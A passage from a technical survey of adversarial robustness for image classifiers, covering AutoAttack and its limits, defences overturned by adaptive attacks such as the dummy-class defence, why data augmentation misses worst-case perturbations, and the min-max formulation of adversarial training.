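Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist maximum-norm attacks. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore have overestimated accuracy under attack by more than four points on average. The two margin losses, CW and DLR, were about equal on average, but on one classifier the CW loss left accuracy 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and it never left accuracy more than 5 points lower.

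### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that testers would not have to tune anything. An image counts as broken if any of the four makes the classifier mislabel it.

- **APGD on cross-entropy.** APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
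- **APGD on a targeted DLR loss.** It makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the class, again with nine targets, and succeeds if that change is within ε.
- **Square Attack.** It makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It reads the logits but never uses a gradient.

The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. Square Attack would almost certainly break the small network, since even a set of 5,000 purely random points would miss every counterexample only about once in a hundred billion tries. Random search does not have this high chance of success in 3,072 dimensions.

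Combining attacks matters because each one can fail badly. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 classifier on which APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy and the targeted APGD runs left 0%. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, the targeted runs left 32.34% and Square Attack left 20.44%. The four together left 18.50%, lower than any one alone, because they succeeded on different images. The targeted runs were the most dependable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any classifier. They also take a lot of computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes an untargeted version that needs less computation and is almost as effective.

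### Too few steps

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much the number of attack steps matters. They took 42 general-purpose image networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and attacked them with PGD in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.25. Each test used five restarts at each of two step sizes. On the popular ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived a 10-step attack and 8.4% survived a 200-step attack. The same increase in steps lowered the survival rate by only 2.0 percentage points on another network, but by at least 20 points on 17 of the 42.

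The accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss of accuracy was −0.006, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Testing every network with 200 steps would identify them, but doing so raised the total computing time from about 2 GPU-hours to 41.

Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the same quick test. They define "drift" as the extra fall in the margin that PGD achieves beyond a single FGSM step, divided by the fall expected if the network were linear. A large drift after 10 steps suggests that PGD is still making progress in a region where the first gradient poorly predicts how the margin changes. Each network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. If a tester could examine only 11 networks closely, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones,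 while choosing by accuracy would find 5.

A small drift is not evidence of robustness at a particular input, though. On the small network, the linear prediction is a fall of 1, FGSM achieves exactly 1, and PGD from the centre adds nothing, so the drift is zero even though there is a counterexample at (1, 1). PGD can also need more than 200 steps to find a counterexample. Huang and colleagues continued to 500 steps on five networks, using only images that had survived 200. Among those where FGSM had fallen well short of the linear prediction and PGD had made up the difference, the longer attack broke another 27.9%.

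The number of steps alone is also a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on several classifiers, and with most fixed step sizes the loss stopped rising after a few steps. APGD reached a higher loss with the same number of steps.

### Signs that an attack is failing

A tester can look for evidence that her attack, rather than the classifier, is responsible for a high accuracy.

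A tester can check the strength of an attack by enlarging the ball. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 in the maximum norm, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier assigns a single class. With ten equally common classes, at most 10% of images can stay correctly classified under a perfect attack, because only one class matches the label given to grey. If 40% do, the attack is missing counterexamples that exist, and it is probably missing some at smaller radii too. Accuracy under attack that rises as ε grows also indicates a weak attack, because the larger ball contains every counterexample in the smaller one.

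She can compare a gradient attack with one that uses no gradients. The gradient attack has more information and should usually do better. When Square Attack leaves 20% and every gradient attack leaves over 30%, as in the example above, the gradients are probably misleading. A small difference is weaker evidence, because Square Attack was the best of the four attacks, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, often by only a point or two.

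Three other tests are equally easy: changing the loss, counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero, and dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 to see whether the result changes. The evaluator should also keep adding attack steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling.

The small network would pass several of these checks at ε = 1, even though it has counterexamples. Its gradient isn't zero anywhere in the square, extra attack steps don't change the result, and attacks using cross-entropy and the CW loss end at the same corner.

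The tester must also check, by reading the defence, that whatever the attack counts as a success is an error by the classifier as people will use it. If the classifier does anything after computing its logits, a standard attack may be searching for something other than such an error. An attack designed around the details of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and many of the field's reversals have come from such attacks.

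### Defences that later attacks overturned

Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. It had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, broke it with a success rate of 100%. Distillation had made the logits very large, which had much the same effect as multiplying them by 100 in the small network, but attacks that used a margin loss still worked.

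In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models set by the defences' own papers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, counts all seven as broken.

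By then researchers knew they had to test defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) examined thirteen defences whose papers included such attempts and circumvented them all. The researchers who proposed these defences knew them best, but had not found the attacks that worked.

In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without any adjustment on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. In 48 cases the accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The single exception differed from its reported accuracy by 0.03 points, and its inventors had tested it with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also ran a modified AutoAttack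 on nine randomised defences and found lower accuracy than reported for all of them, by more than 10 points in seven cases. Talluri writes that the overestimate exceeded 10 points "in most cases", which is true of the randomised defences but not of the deterministic ones.

The counts show that competent researchers, writing for selective conferences, often concluded that a classifier was robust because it passed a weak test. They don't give the probability that the next defence will fail, because these defences are not a random sample. The same mistake has continued since. Talluri describes defences that use an image generator to clean the input before classifying it. Their measured robustness fell sharply once other researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the defences' randomness enough times. Defences for language models have a similar record against adaptive attacks.

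### The dummy-class defence

A more recent reversal involves a defence that researchers had tested with AutoAttack itself. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed giving a classifier twice as many outputs as classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier then has an ordinary output and a "dummy" output for each of the ten classes. During training, an unaltered picture of a cat gets a label that is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while an attacked picture gets the label "dummy cat". When the classifier is in use, a final step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

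Wang and colleagues added the dummy classes to a network that they trained on attacked images. Its accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and from 46.74% to 58.61% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The results looked excellent, because most methods raise one of these accuracies but lower the other.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that the second figure was far too high. AutoAttack tries to push any other output above the output for the correct class, and on this network the easiest one to push up is the paired dummy. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 4, "dummy cat" 3 and "dog" 2, and an attack changes them to 2, 6 and 3. AutoAttack counts this as a success because "cat" no longer has the highest logit, but the final step converts "dummy cat" to "cat", so the classifier's answer is still right. The attack has even moved the adversary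 further from a wrong answer, since "dog" was 2 points behind the higher of the two cat outputs and is now 3 points behind. Targeted runs have the same weakness, because their loss compares the target with "cat" and ignores "dummy cat", which can stay above both.

For the classifier as people use it, an input is a counterexample only if

max(z_y, z_dummy) < the highest logit among all the other outputs,

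where z_dummy is the logit of the dummy paired with y. Yu and colleagues built their attack around this rule. It raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses,

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(dummy), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_dummy))).

If the ordinary output is larger than its dummy, α is close to 1 and the attack mostly lowers the ordinary output. Otherwise it mostly lowers the dummy. The constant c sets how sharply α switches, and a gradual switch worked better than an abrupt one. The attack also divides the logits by the gap between the top two to avoid the scaling problem. It typically reduced accuracy more in 3 steps than AutoAttack had in 4,900.

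The accuracy fell to 32.01% after 100 steps, and to 29.52% with a 1,000-step version that adds targeted runs. The accuracy of two other networks with dummy classes fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. All three networks scored lower than their counterparts without dummy classes did under AutoAttack (46.74%, 47.72% and 46.70%). The counterparts might also do worse against a better attack, so the comparison isn't exact, but the dummy classes probably made the classifiers less robust.

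Yu and colleagues give two different sets of numbers for the main network:

| Attack | Main results | Opening comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 62.71% | 60.64% |
| CW loss, 100 steps | 73.03% | 71.72% |
| AutoAttack | 58.61% | 56.80% |
| New attack, 100 steps | 32.01% | 35.60% |
| New attack, 1,000 steps | 29.52% | 26.42% |
| Fall from AutoAttack to the lowest figure | 29.09 points | 30.38 points |

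Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but part of it probably comes from reusing published figures. Their main results for PGD and AutoAttack match, to the last digit, the averages over three training runs that Wang and colleagues had published. The same is true for the other five networks with dummy classes, so Yu and colleagues appear to have copied these numbers instead of measuring them again. The headline fall from 58.61% to 29.52% therefore compares a published average with a new measurement. The opening comparison may come from a different trained copy of the network. That would explain why the standard attacks give slightly lower results there, but not why the new attack does worse at 100 steps and better at 1,000. Whichever column is right, the attack that fits the decision rule lowers accuracy by about 30 points.

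Wang and colleagues had considered an adversary who knows about the dummy classes. In their threat model, the adversary has the whole network but not the final conversion step. They argued that this step is not part of the network and that the order of the dummy outputs could be secret. This restriction is weak because the network learns to give about a quarter of its probability to the paired dummy on unaltered images, so an adversary could probably work out the pairs by running it on a few such images.

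They also tried a targeted attack, with 10 steps and one random target per image. Accuracy was about 70% under this attack and 65% under the untargeted version, which they took as evidence that targeting does not help. But on the network without dummy classes, accuracy was 73% under the same targeted attack and 52% under an untargeted attack with the same number of steps, so the targeted attack was too weak to test the defence.

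On ordinary networks, the CW loss is usually at least as effective as cross-entropy, but here it left accuracy at 73.03%, about 10 points higher than PGD with cross-entropy did. Comparing the two losses would also have given a tester a reason to look more closely at the decision rule.

AutoAttack's figure of 58.61% and Yu and colleagues' own 29.52% are both only upper bounds on the defence's true robust accuracy, although they write at one point that AutoAttack "certifies" the defence at the higher figure.

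### Whether standard suites have settled the matter

The dummy-class defence may be an oddity, and there is some evidence that AutoAttack is strong enough to settle how robust ordinary classifiers are. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) automatically selected combinations of attacks using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. It limited them in advance to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. In the maximum norm, even with 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 classifiers, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. When strong attacks with different designs agree this closely on a conventional classifier, a much lower robust accuracy would be surprising.

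The new combinations improve on AutoAttack more in the Euclidean norm than in the maximum norm. They matched or beat it on all 13 classifiers at every budget, and at 12,000 queries they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. One ImageNet classifier kept 15.5% accuracy against the new combinations, compared with 20.3% against AutoAttack. Researchers use the maximum norm most for both training and testing, which may be why its attacks have less room for improvement.

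Agreement between attacks also means little if they share an assumption. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledge that these can't fairly evaluate a defence that masks gradients. They also count an attack as successful when the correct class no longer has the highest output, which is the definition that failed on the dummy classes. Running more of these attacks for longer would not fix that.

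The maintainers of the standard tools don't treat them as final either. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and said that it was not the ultimate attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists the best known accuracy for each classifier next to its AutoAttack figure, which allows for other attacks that find more errors than AutoAttack does.

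To know that one classifier is more robust than another, an engineer needs an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the worse one, which an attack provides, and a lower bound on that of the better one, which requires a proof. To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new classifier with 4,000 queries and rejecting it if its accuracy is already below that of an established one after 12,000. In their example, the new classifier's accuracy is lower at every radius, and they conclude that it is less robust. More queries could only lower the new classifier's accuracy, but the established classifier's result is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further, as happened to the network with dummy classes.

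## What data augmentation ensures and what it does not

Data augmentation adds altered images to a classifier's training data to help it classify altered images correctly. An engineer picks a transformation that doesn't change the correct class, applies random versions of it to the training images, and gives each copy the label of its original. She then trains the network on the originals and the copies together. Which transformations preserve the class depends on the task. For example, mirroring a photo of a cat doesn't change its class, but mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign.

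A developer who adds perturbed copies of the training data to make a classifier robust in a ball around each training input has to choose the radius ε, the norm and a way of sampling. Casadio and colleagues describe the goal of this procedure as classification robustness, which means that the classifier assigns the right class to every input in the ball. But training on sampled copies minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the classifier gets some inputs in the ball wrong.

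### An average in place of a maximum

Let δ be a perturbation that the engineer draws from some distribution, such as uniform noise in the ball. Data augmentation looks for the weights that minimise

the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the average of L(x + δ, y) over random δ.

In practice, a few sampled copies stand in for the inner average. Local robustness depends on the worst perturbation, so the matching objective would be

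the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ of size at most ε.

The maximum loss over a region can be much larger than the average. For the small network, the loss averages about 0.31 over the square around (0, 0) with ε = 1, barely above the 0.29 at the centre, but it reaches 2.04 at (1, 1).

The two objectives would agree on robustness if training reduced the misclassified share of the ball to exactly zero. Logits vary continuously, so any input with a negative margin has a small region around it where the margin is also negative, and this region takes up more than zero of the ball. If the misclassified share were zero, there could therefore be no input with a negative margin. But a finite number of copies can't show that the share is zero, only that it is probably small.

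Suppose the engineer trains the small network on 100 random copies of (0, 0), all labelled A. As the introduction showed, there is about a 61% chance that all of them miss the misclassified corner. In that case, the network classifies every copy correctly even though it is not locally robust. If she keeps drawing new copies as training goes on, the chance that they all miss the corner falls to 0.7% after 1,000 draws. In two dimensions, augmentation would therefore probably expose the problem.

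### Ordinary noise, blur and other corruptions

Average accuracy is the right measure when nobody chooses the perturbation. Researchers define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over a set of corruptions, such as noise, blur and compression artifacts. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant and consistently helpful approach to this problem.

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) measured how much data augmentation improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 standard corruptions. A network trained with only random crops and mirroring reached 71.55%. TrivialAugment, which applies randomly selected simple image operations, raised this to 87.1%, and adding random noise and erased patches raised it to 91.71%. The added noise was of different types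 from those in the test set.

The full method also uses a million images from a generative model, some of them repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. It reached 92.41% accuracy on corrupted images, and 93.54% with longer training. Accuracy on uncorrupted images also rose, from 94.61% to 97.01%. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the simple operations. The full method mattered more on TinyImageNet, a harder benchmark, where accuracy on corrupted images roughly doubled from 24.67% to 50.15%.

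The benefit depends on which corruptions the engineer samples. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on specific corruptions did not help with unseen ones. Training on a broad mixture generalizes better. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to be more varied and unlike the usual ones, Siedel and colleagues' best network reached 88.4%, compared with 70.5% for the baseline.

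Even for corruptions, average accuracy is a poor measure of the worst case. If a classifier failed on every image under exactly one of the 15 corruptions, its average accuracy would be 93.3%, almost the same as the best result above, but its accuracy would be zero if someone chose the worst corruption for each image. Real failures are probably concentrated on fewer images, but choosing the corruption for each image would still produce a higher error rate than the average.

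### Why random copies miss the worst case

Consider a linear classifier with two classes whose margin is a sum of 3,072 pixel values, each weighted by +1 or −1. Suppose the margin at some image is 200ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3 at each pixel. The noise at different pixels is independent, so the variances add, and the standard deviation of the margin is √(3,072/3) · ε = 32ε.

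Noise changes the class only if it lowers the margin by more than 200ε, or 6.25 standard deviations. This happens about twice in ten billion draws, so an engineer could train on a billion noisy copies of this image without seeing an error. An adversary who moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 3,072ε. He therefore needs only 6.5% of the change that the ε-ball allows at each pixel to change the class.

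Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that in d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long, in the Euclidean norm, as the shortest adversarial one to change the class. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The result holds for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundaries curve gently enough, and the estimates were accurate for the leading image networks of the time.

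They also considered an adversary who can choose any combination of m random directions. This adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that changes the classification. If m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10, so a mostly random perturbation can still be dangerous if an adversary has a little control over it.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a bound on the chance of finding an error by sampling. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance a from the input, a uniformly random point in a Euclidean ball of radius b lands on the wrong side with probability at most

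½ · (1 − a²/b²)^(d/2).

With b = 2a and d = 3,072, this is less than 10⁻¹⁹², so random sampling would essentially never find the error, even though the ball's radius is twice what an adversary needs.

They then compared attacks and noise on real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against automobile, and trained a network on each. The attack moved along the gradient direction until the class changed. It succeeded on about 90% of the correctly classified test images (the median over nine problems). For each of these images they also drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a fixed multiple of the length of the successful attack:

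| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | Images on which at least one of 2,000 draws changed the class |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For the longest perturbations, the flat-boundary formula gives a chance of at most about one in ten million per draw, which would affect almost no images. In fact, 40.57% were affected, so the formula's estimate is far too low for these networks. Their boundaries may be curved, or the attack may have overestimated the distance to them because it searched in only one direction. The errors are still very hard to find with noise of a similar size to the attack.

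This is partly because typical inputs lie some distance from the boundary. In another of Sutton and colleagues' models, where typical inputs lie next to the boundary, the chance that noise changes the class does not shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. A classifier that handles noise well can therefore have the kind of boundary that makes random tests miss adversarial examples.

Sutton and colleagues also trained networks while adding new uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel each time the network saw an image. The attack still succeeded on 85% to nearly 100% of test images, depending on the problem. It succeeded more often than it had without the noise on seven of the nine problems, and the successful attacks were shorter on average on all nine. Training with noise may have brought the boundary closer, or it may only have made the gradient a better guide to it. In either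 case, the results for these networks are not evidence that noise protects against an attack.

Stronger noise did not solve the problem. With noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the attack's success rate ranged from 74% to 99%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures of ships and trucks fell from 95.8% to 85.4%.

### How many copies would be enough?

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked when augmented data guarantees some distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the original training points. For linear classifiers in d dimensions that label all the original and augmented points correctly, this guarantee requires at least d + 1 augmented points. If placed perfectly, d + 1 points also guarantee the largest possible distance, but placing them that way requires already knowing the best boundary.

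Random copies are much less efficient. Suppose she adds N copies in total, each at distance r from its original in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − p, the distance that they guarantee is no more than

r · √((2 ln N + 2 ln(1/p)) / d).

With d = 3,072, a million copies and p = 0.05, noise of size r guarantees robustness only to perturbations up to about 0.1r. Guaranteeing robustness to perturbations up to 0.5r would require more than 10¹⁶⁵ copies.

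Far fewer copies are needed if the noise is much larger than the distance to be guaranteed. Rajput and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen noise size, the number of copies needs to grow only polynomially with the dimension d. But once the noise exceeds roughly √d times the largest distance that can be guaranteed, copies from different classes mix, and no linear classifier can separate them.

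These results concern the worst classifier that fits the data. Training may well find a better one, so the results limit what augmentation guarantees rather than what it can achieve.

### What random sampling can prove

Random samples can rigorously bound how often a trained network fails. If an engineer draws n independent perturbations and the network makes no errors on them, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/n of perturbations from the distribution she sampled. The bound doesn't apply to other distributions. She can't reuse the augmented copies from training for this test, because the network has already been fitted to them.

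This fraction can be a sensible target when perturbations are random rather than chosen by an adversary. *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods by this standard, which it calls probabilistic robustness, and by their resistance to attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all, partly because worst-case training reduces accuracy. But a tiny fraction doesn't imply local robustness, as the linear classifier with a margin of 200ε shows. Some classifiers do have a worst-case guarantee because they take a vote over a network's predictions on many noisy copies of each input, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network.

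Testing individual points can also prove local robustness if the engineer knows a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margins at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs (a Lipschitz bound). If a tested input has a positive margin m, every input closer than m/L to it also has a positive margin. Each test therefore covers a ball of radius m/L, and if these balls together cover the ε-ball, the classifier is locally robust.

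For the small network, L = 19 is valid everywhere in the maximum norm. With ε = 0.8, a 50 × 50 grid of tests is enough to prove local robustness at (0, 0). Every input in the square is within 0.016 of a grid point, so its margin is at most 19 × 0.016 = 0.304 below the margin at that point. The lowest margin on the grid is 0.316, so the margin is positive throughout the square.

A tighter Lipschitz bound makes the proof much shorter. The unit h2 stays at zero in this square, so L = 1 is valid there. A single test at the centre then gives a margin of at least 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 everywhere in the square.

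For images, the number of tests needed becomes enormous. Any two corners of a maximum-norm ball differ by 2ε in at least one pixel value, so a test that covers a radius smaller than ε can't cover both. If every test covers a radius below ε, even 0.99ε, the engineer needs at least one test for each corner, which means 2^3,072, or about 10⁹²⁵, tests for a CIFAR-10 image. The realistic alternative is a Lipschitz bound so tight that one test at the centre covers the whole ball. Albarghouthi notes that several methods train or construct networks to have such a bound.

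### A direct comparison

Casadio and colleagues compared augmentation with other training methods on two datasets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their version of a German traffic-sign dataset has 12,660 training and 4,170 test images, each 48 × 48 pixels. The main networks were small, with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units.

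Augmentation added two extra images for each training image, both within ε = 0.1 of the original in the maximum norm. These were either copies perturbed uniformly at random or copies made with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Accuracy on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images rose from 88.2% to 88.6% with random copies and 88.8% with FGSM copies. On traffic signs, it rose from 92.4% to 92.8% and 94.5%, respectively.

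Under PGD attack, however, both kinds of augmentation made the small networks less robust than the baseline, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. They repeated the comparison with an 18-layer convolutional network, because augmentation is known to need larger networks. Augmentation made this network more robust than the baseline, but less robust than the methods that add a robustness penalty to the loss and use PGD to find violations. These results show that accuracy on ordinary images can improve while robustness gets worse. They don't show that more augmentation would also harm a small network, because the experiments used only two copies per image.

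Random sampling did not help judge robustness here, because its scores were all between 98% and 100%. Casadio and colleagues therefore also used the verifier Marabou, on 200 test images from each dataset and on networks with 30 hidden units instead of 100, to make the proofs feasible. The table shows the share of images for which Marabou proved each property at ε = 0.1. Each column after the first two represents a network trained with a penalty for violating the named definition.

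| Property and dataset | Baseline | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Classification robustness, traffic signs | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Standard robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Standard robustness, traffic signs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz training raised the number of images with a proved class from 3 to 68 out of 200. On traffic signs, it raised the number only from 1 to 9. The high scores for standard robustness are weak evidence that the class stays the same, because that property allowed the outputs to move by 10. The 34% score for classification robustness suggests that such a change was often enough to alter the class.

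Casadio and colleagues' evidence about augmentation comes entirely from attacks. They did not run Marabou on any network trained with augmentation, so they don't report whether augmentation makes local robustness provable on more images or fewer.

### Augmentation combined with adversarial training

Augmentation can also support adversarial training, which uses an attack to perturb the training images at each step. Augmentation first transforms an image, for example by cropping it, and the attack then looks for a damaging perturbation in the ball around the transformed image. This gives the attack more varied starting points.

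For some time, stronger augmentation seemed to add little to adversarial training beyond what simple random crops achieved. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack at some point starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Several groups found that stronger augmentation reduced this decline but did not raise the best accuracy under attack that the network reached on test images during training.

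Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a clear gain by adding weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it as the final network. Their most successful augmentation was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another and mixes the labels to match. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for the same network design under a strong set of attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack:

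| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | not listed here | 57.50% |

Without weight averaging, simple crops alone added more than 11 points. On a larger network, replacing crops with CutMix raised accuracy under attack from 57.17% to 60.07% and accuracy on unaltered images from 86.02% to 87.25%.

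Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by comparing snapshots of the network from one training run with CutMix. Three snapshots had about the same accuracy under attack, but each misclassified, on average, 888 of the 10,000 test images that the other two classified correctly. Averaging the weights works somewhat like taking a majority vote among the snapshots, which removes many of these errors. With crops alone, later snapshots get worse because of robust overfitting, so including them in the average helps less.

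The choice of augmentation still matters. MixUp, which blends two whole images, improved on crops by only 0.91 points. Inverting the colours or reducing their number made the network less robust. CutMix added only half a point on a dataset of house numbers, where images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

Later work has moved from transforming the training images to generating new ones. According to Siedel and colleagues, all the top networks for adversarial robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard use generated images in training, whereas the top networks for corruption robustness use only simple image operations. The adversarial rankings are based on accuracy under attack, so they show that networks trained this way withstand more of the known attacks, but they do not prove that the networks are locally robust on the images where those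 attacks fail.

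## Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

Adversarial training replaces the random copies of data augmentation with copies that an attack has altered to raise the network's loss as much as it can. It improves accuracy under attack far more than random noise does, and later, stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of the best networks trained this way by only a few percentage points. But the attack may not find the worst input in the ball around a training image, so a low training loss doesn't prove local robustness even at the training images.

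### The objective and the training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum loss L(θ, x + δ, y) in the ball. Data augmentation only approximates this worst-case objective.

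The adversary tries to find the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss (the inner maximum), and the engineer tries to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low (the outer minimum).

Solving the min-max problem of adversarial training well enough would guarantee local robustness at most training images. If the cross-entropy loss at an input is below log 2, or about 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. So if the maximum loss over a ball around the input is below 0.69, the network is locally robust there. If these maxima average 0.07 over the training images, at most about 10% of the images can have a maximum of 0.69 or higher.

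Computing the inner maximum exactly takes far too long on a large network, so the training loop uses PGD in its place. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with seven PGD steps of size 2/255, starting from a random point in its ball.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and adjust the weights to lower it.
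4. Continue with the next batch, and go through the whole training set many times.

The attack has to start again on every pass because the weights have changed. Each image then gets a new random starting point, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch.

Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight gradient computations per weight update, while ordinary training needs one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original recipe at about 83 hours on their hardware. They reduced PGD training to 69 minutes on a different network, using a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

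The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%, and that of a narrower version fell from 92.7% to 79.4%. Their smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD. A boundary that separates whole balls around the data points is more complicated than one that separates only the points, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

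TRADES, a popular variant from 2019, lets the engineer set this trade-off. It minimises

L(x, y) + β · the maximum, over the ball, of the difference between the network's probabilities at x and at x + δ.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second, weighted by β, rewards answers that stay the same across the ball. TRADES also uses PGD to search for the maximum, so it has the same gap as the original method.

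### When the gradient at the attacked input is the right one

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which it does.

Write φ(θ) for the maximum loss over the ball. Suppose that the ball is closed and bounded, that the loss has a slope in every weight, and that these slopes vary continuously with the weights and the perturbation. Suppose also that a single perturbation δ* reaches the maximum. Then

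∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with both gradients taken with respect to the weights.

So one can find the worst perturbation δ*, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights. A small change in the weights may move δ*, but this has a negligible effect on the loss because δ* already maximizes it.

Real training breaks these conditions in several ways. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope jumps, but training almost never lands exactly on one, so Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss this problem. Ties between perturbations are a more serious problem. They state as a corollary that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss, but this can fail when several perturbations tie for worst. For example, suppose the loss is θ · δ, with a single weight θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0, every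 δ ties. Choosing δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, so gradient descent lowers θ below 0, which raises |θ|.

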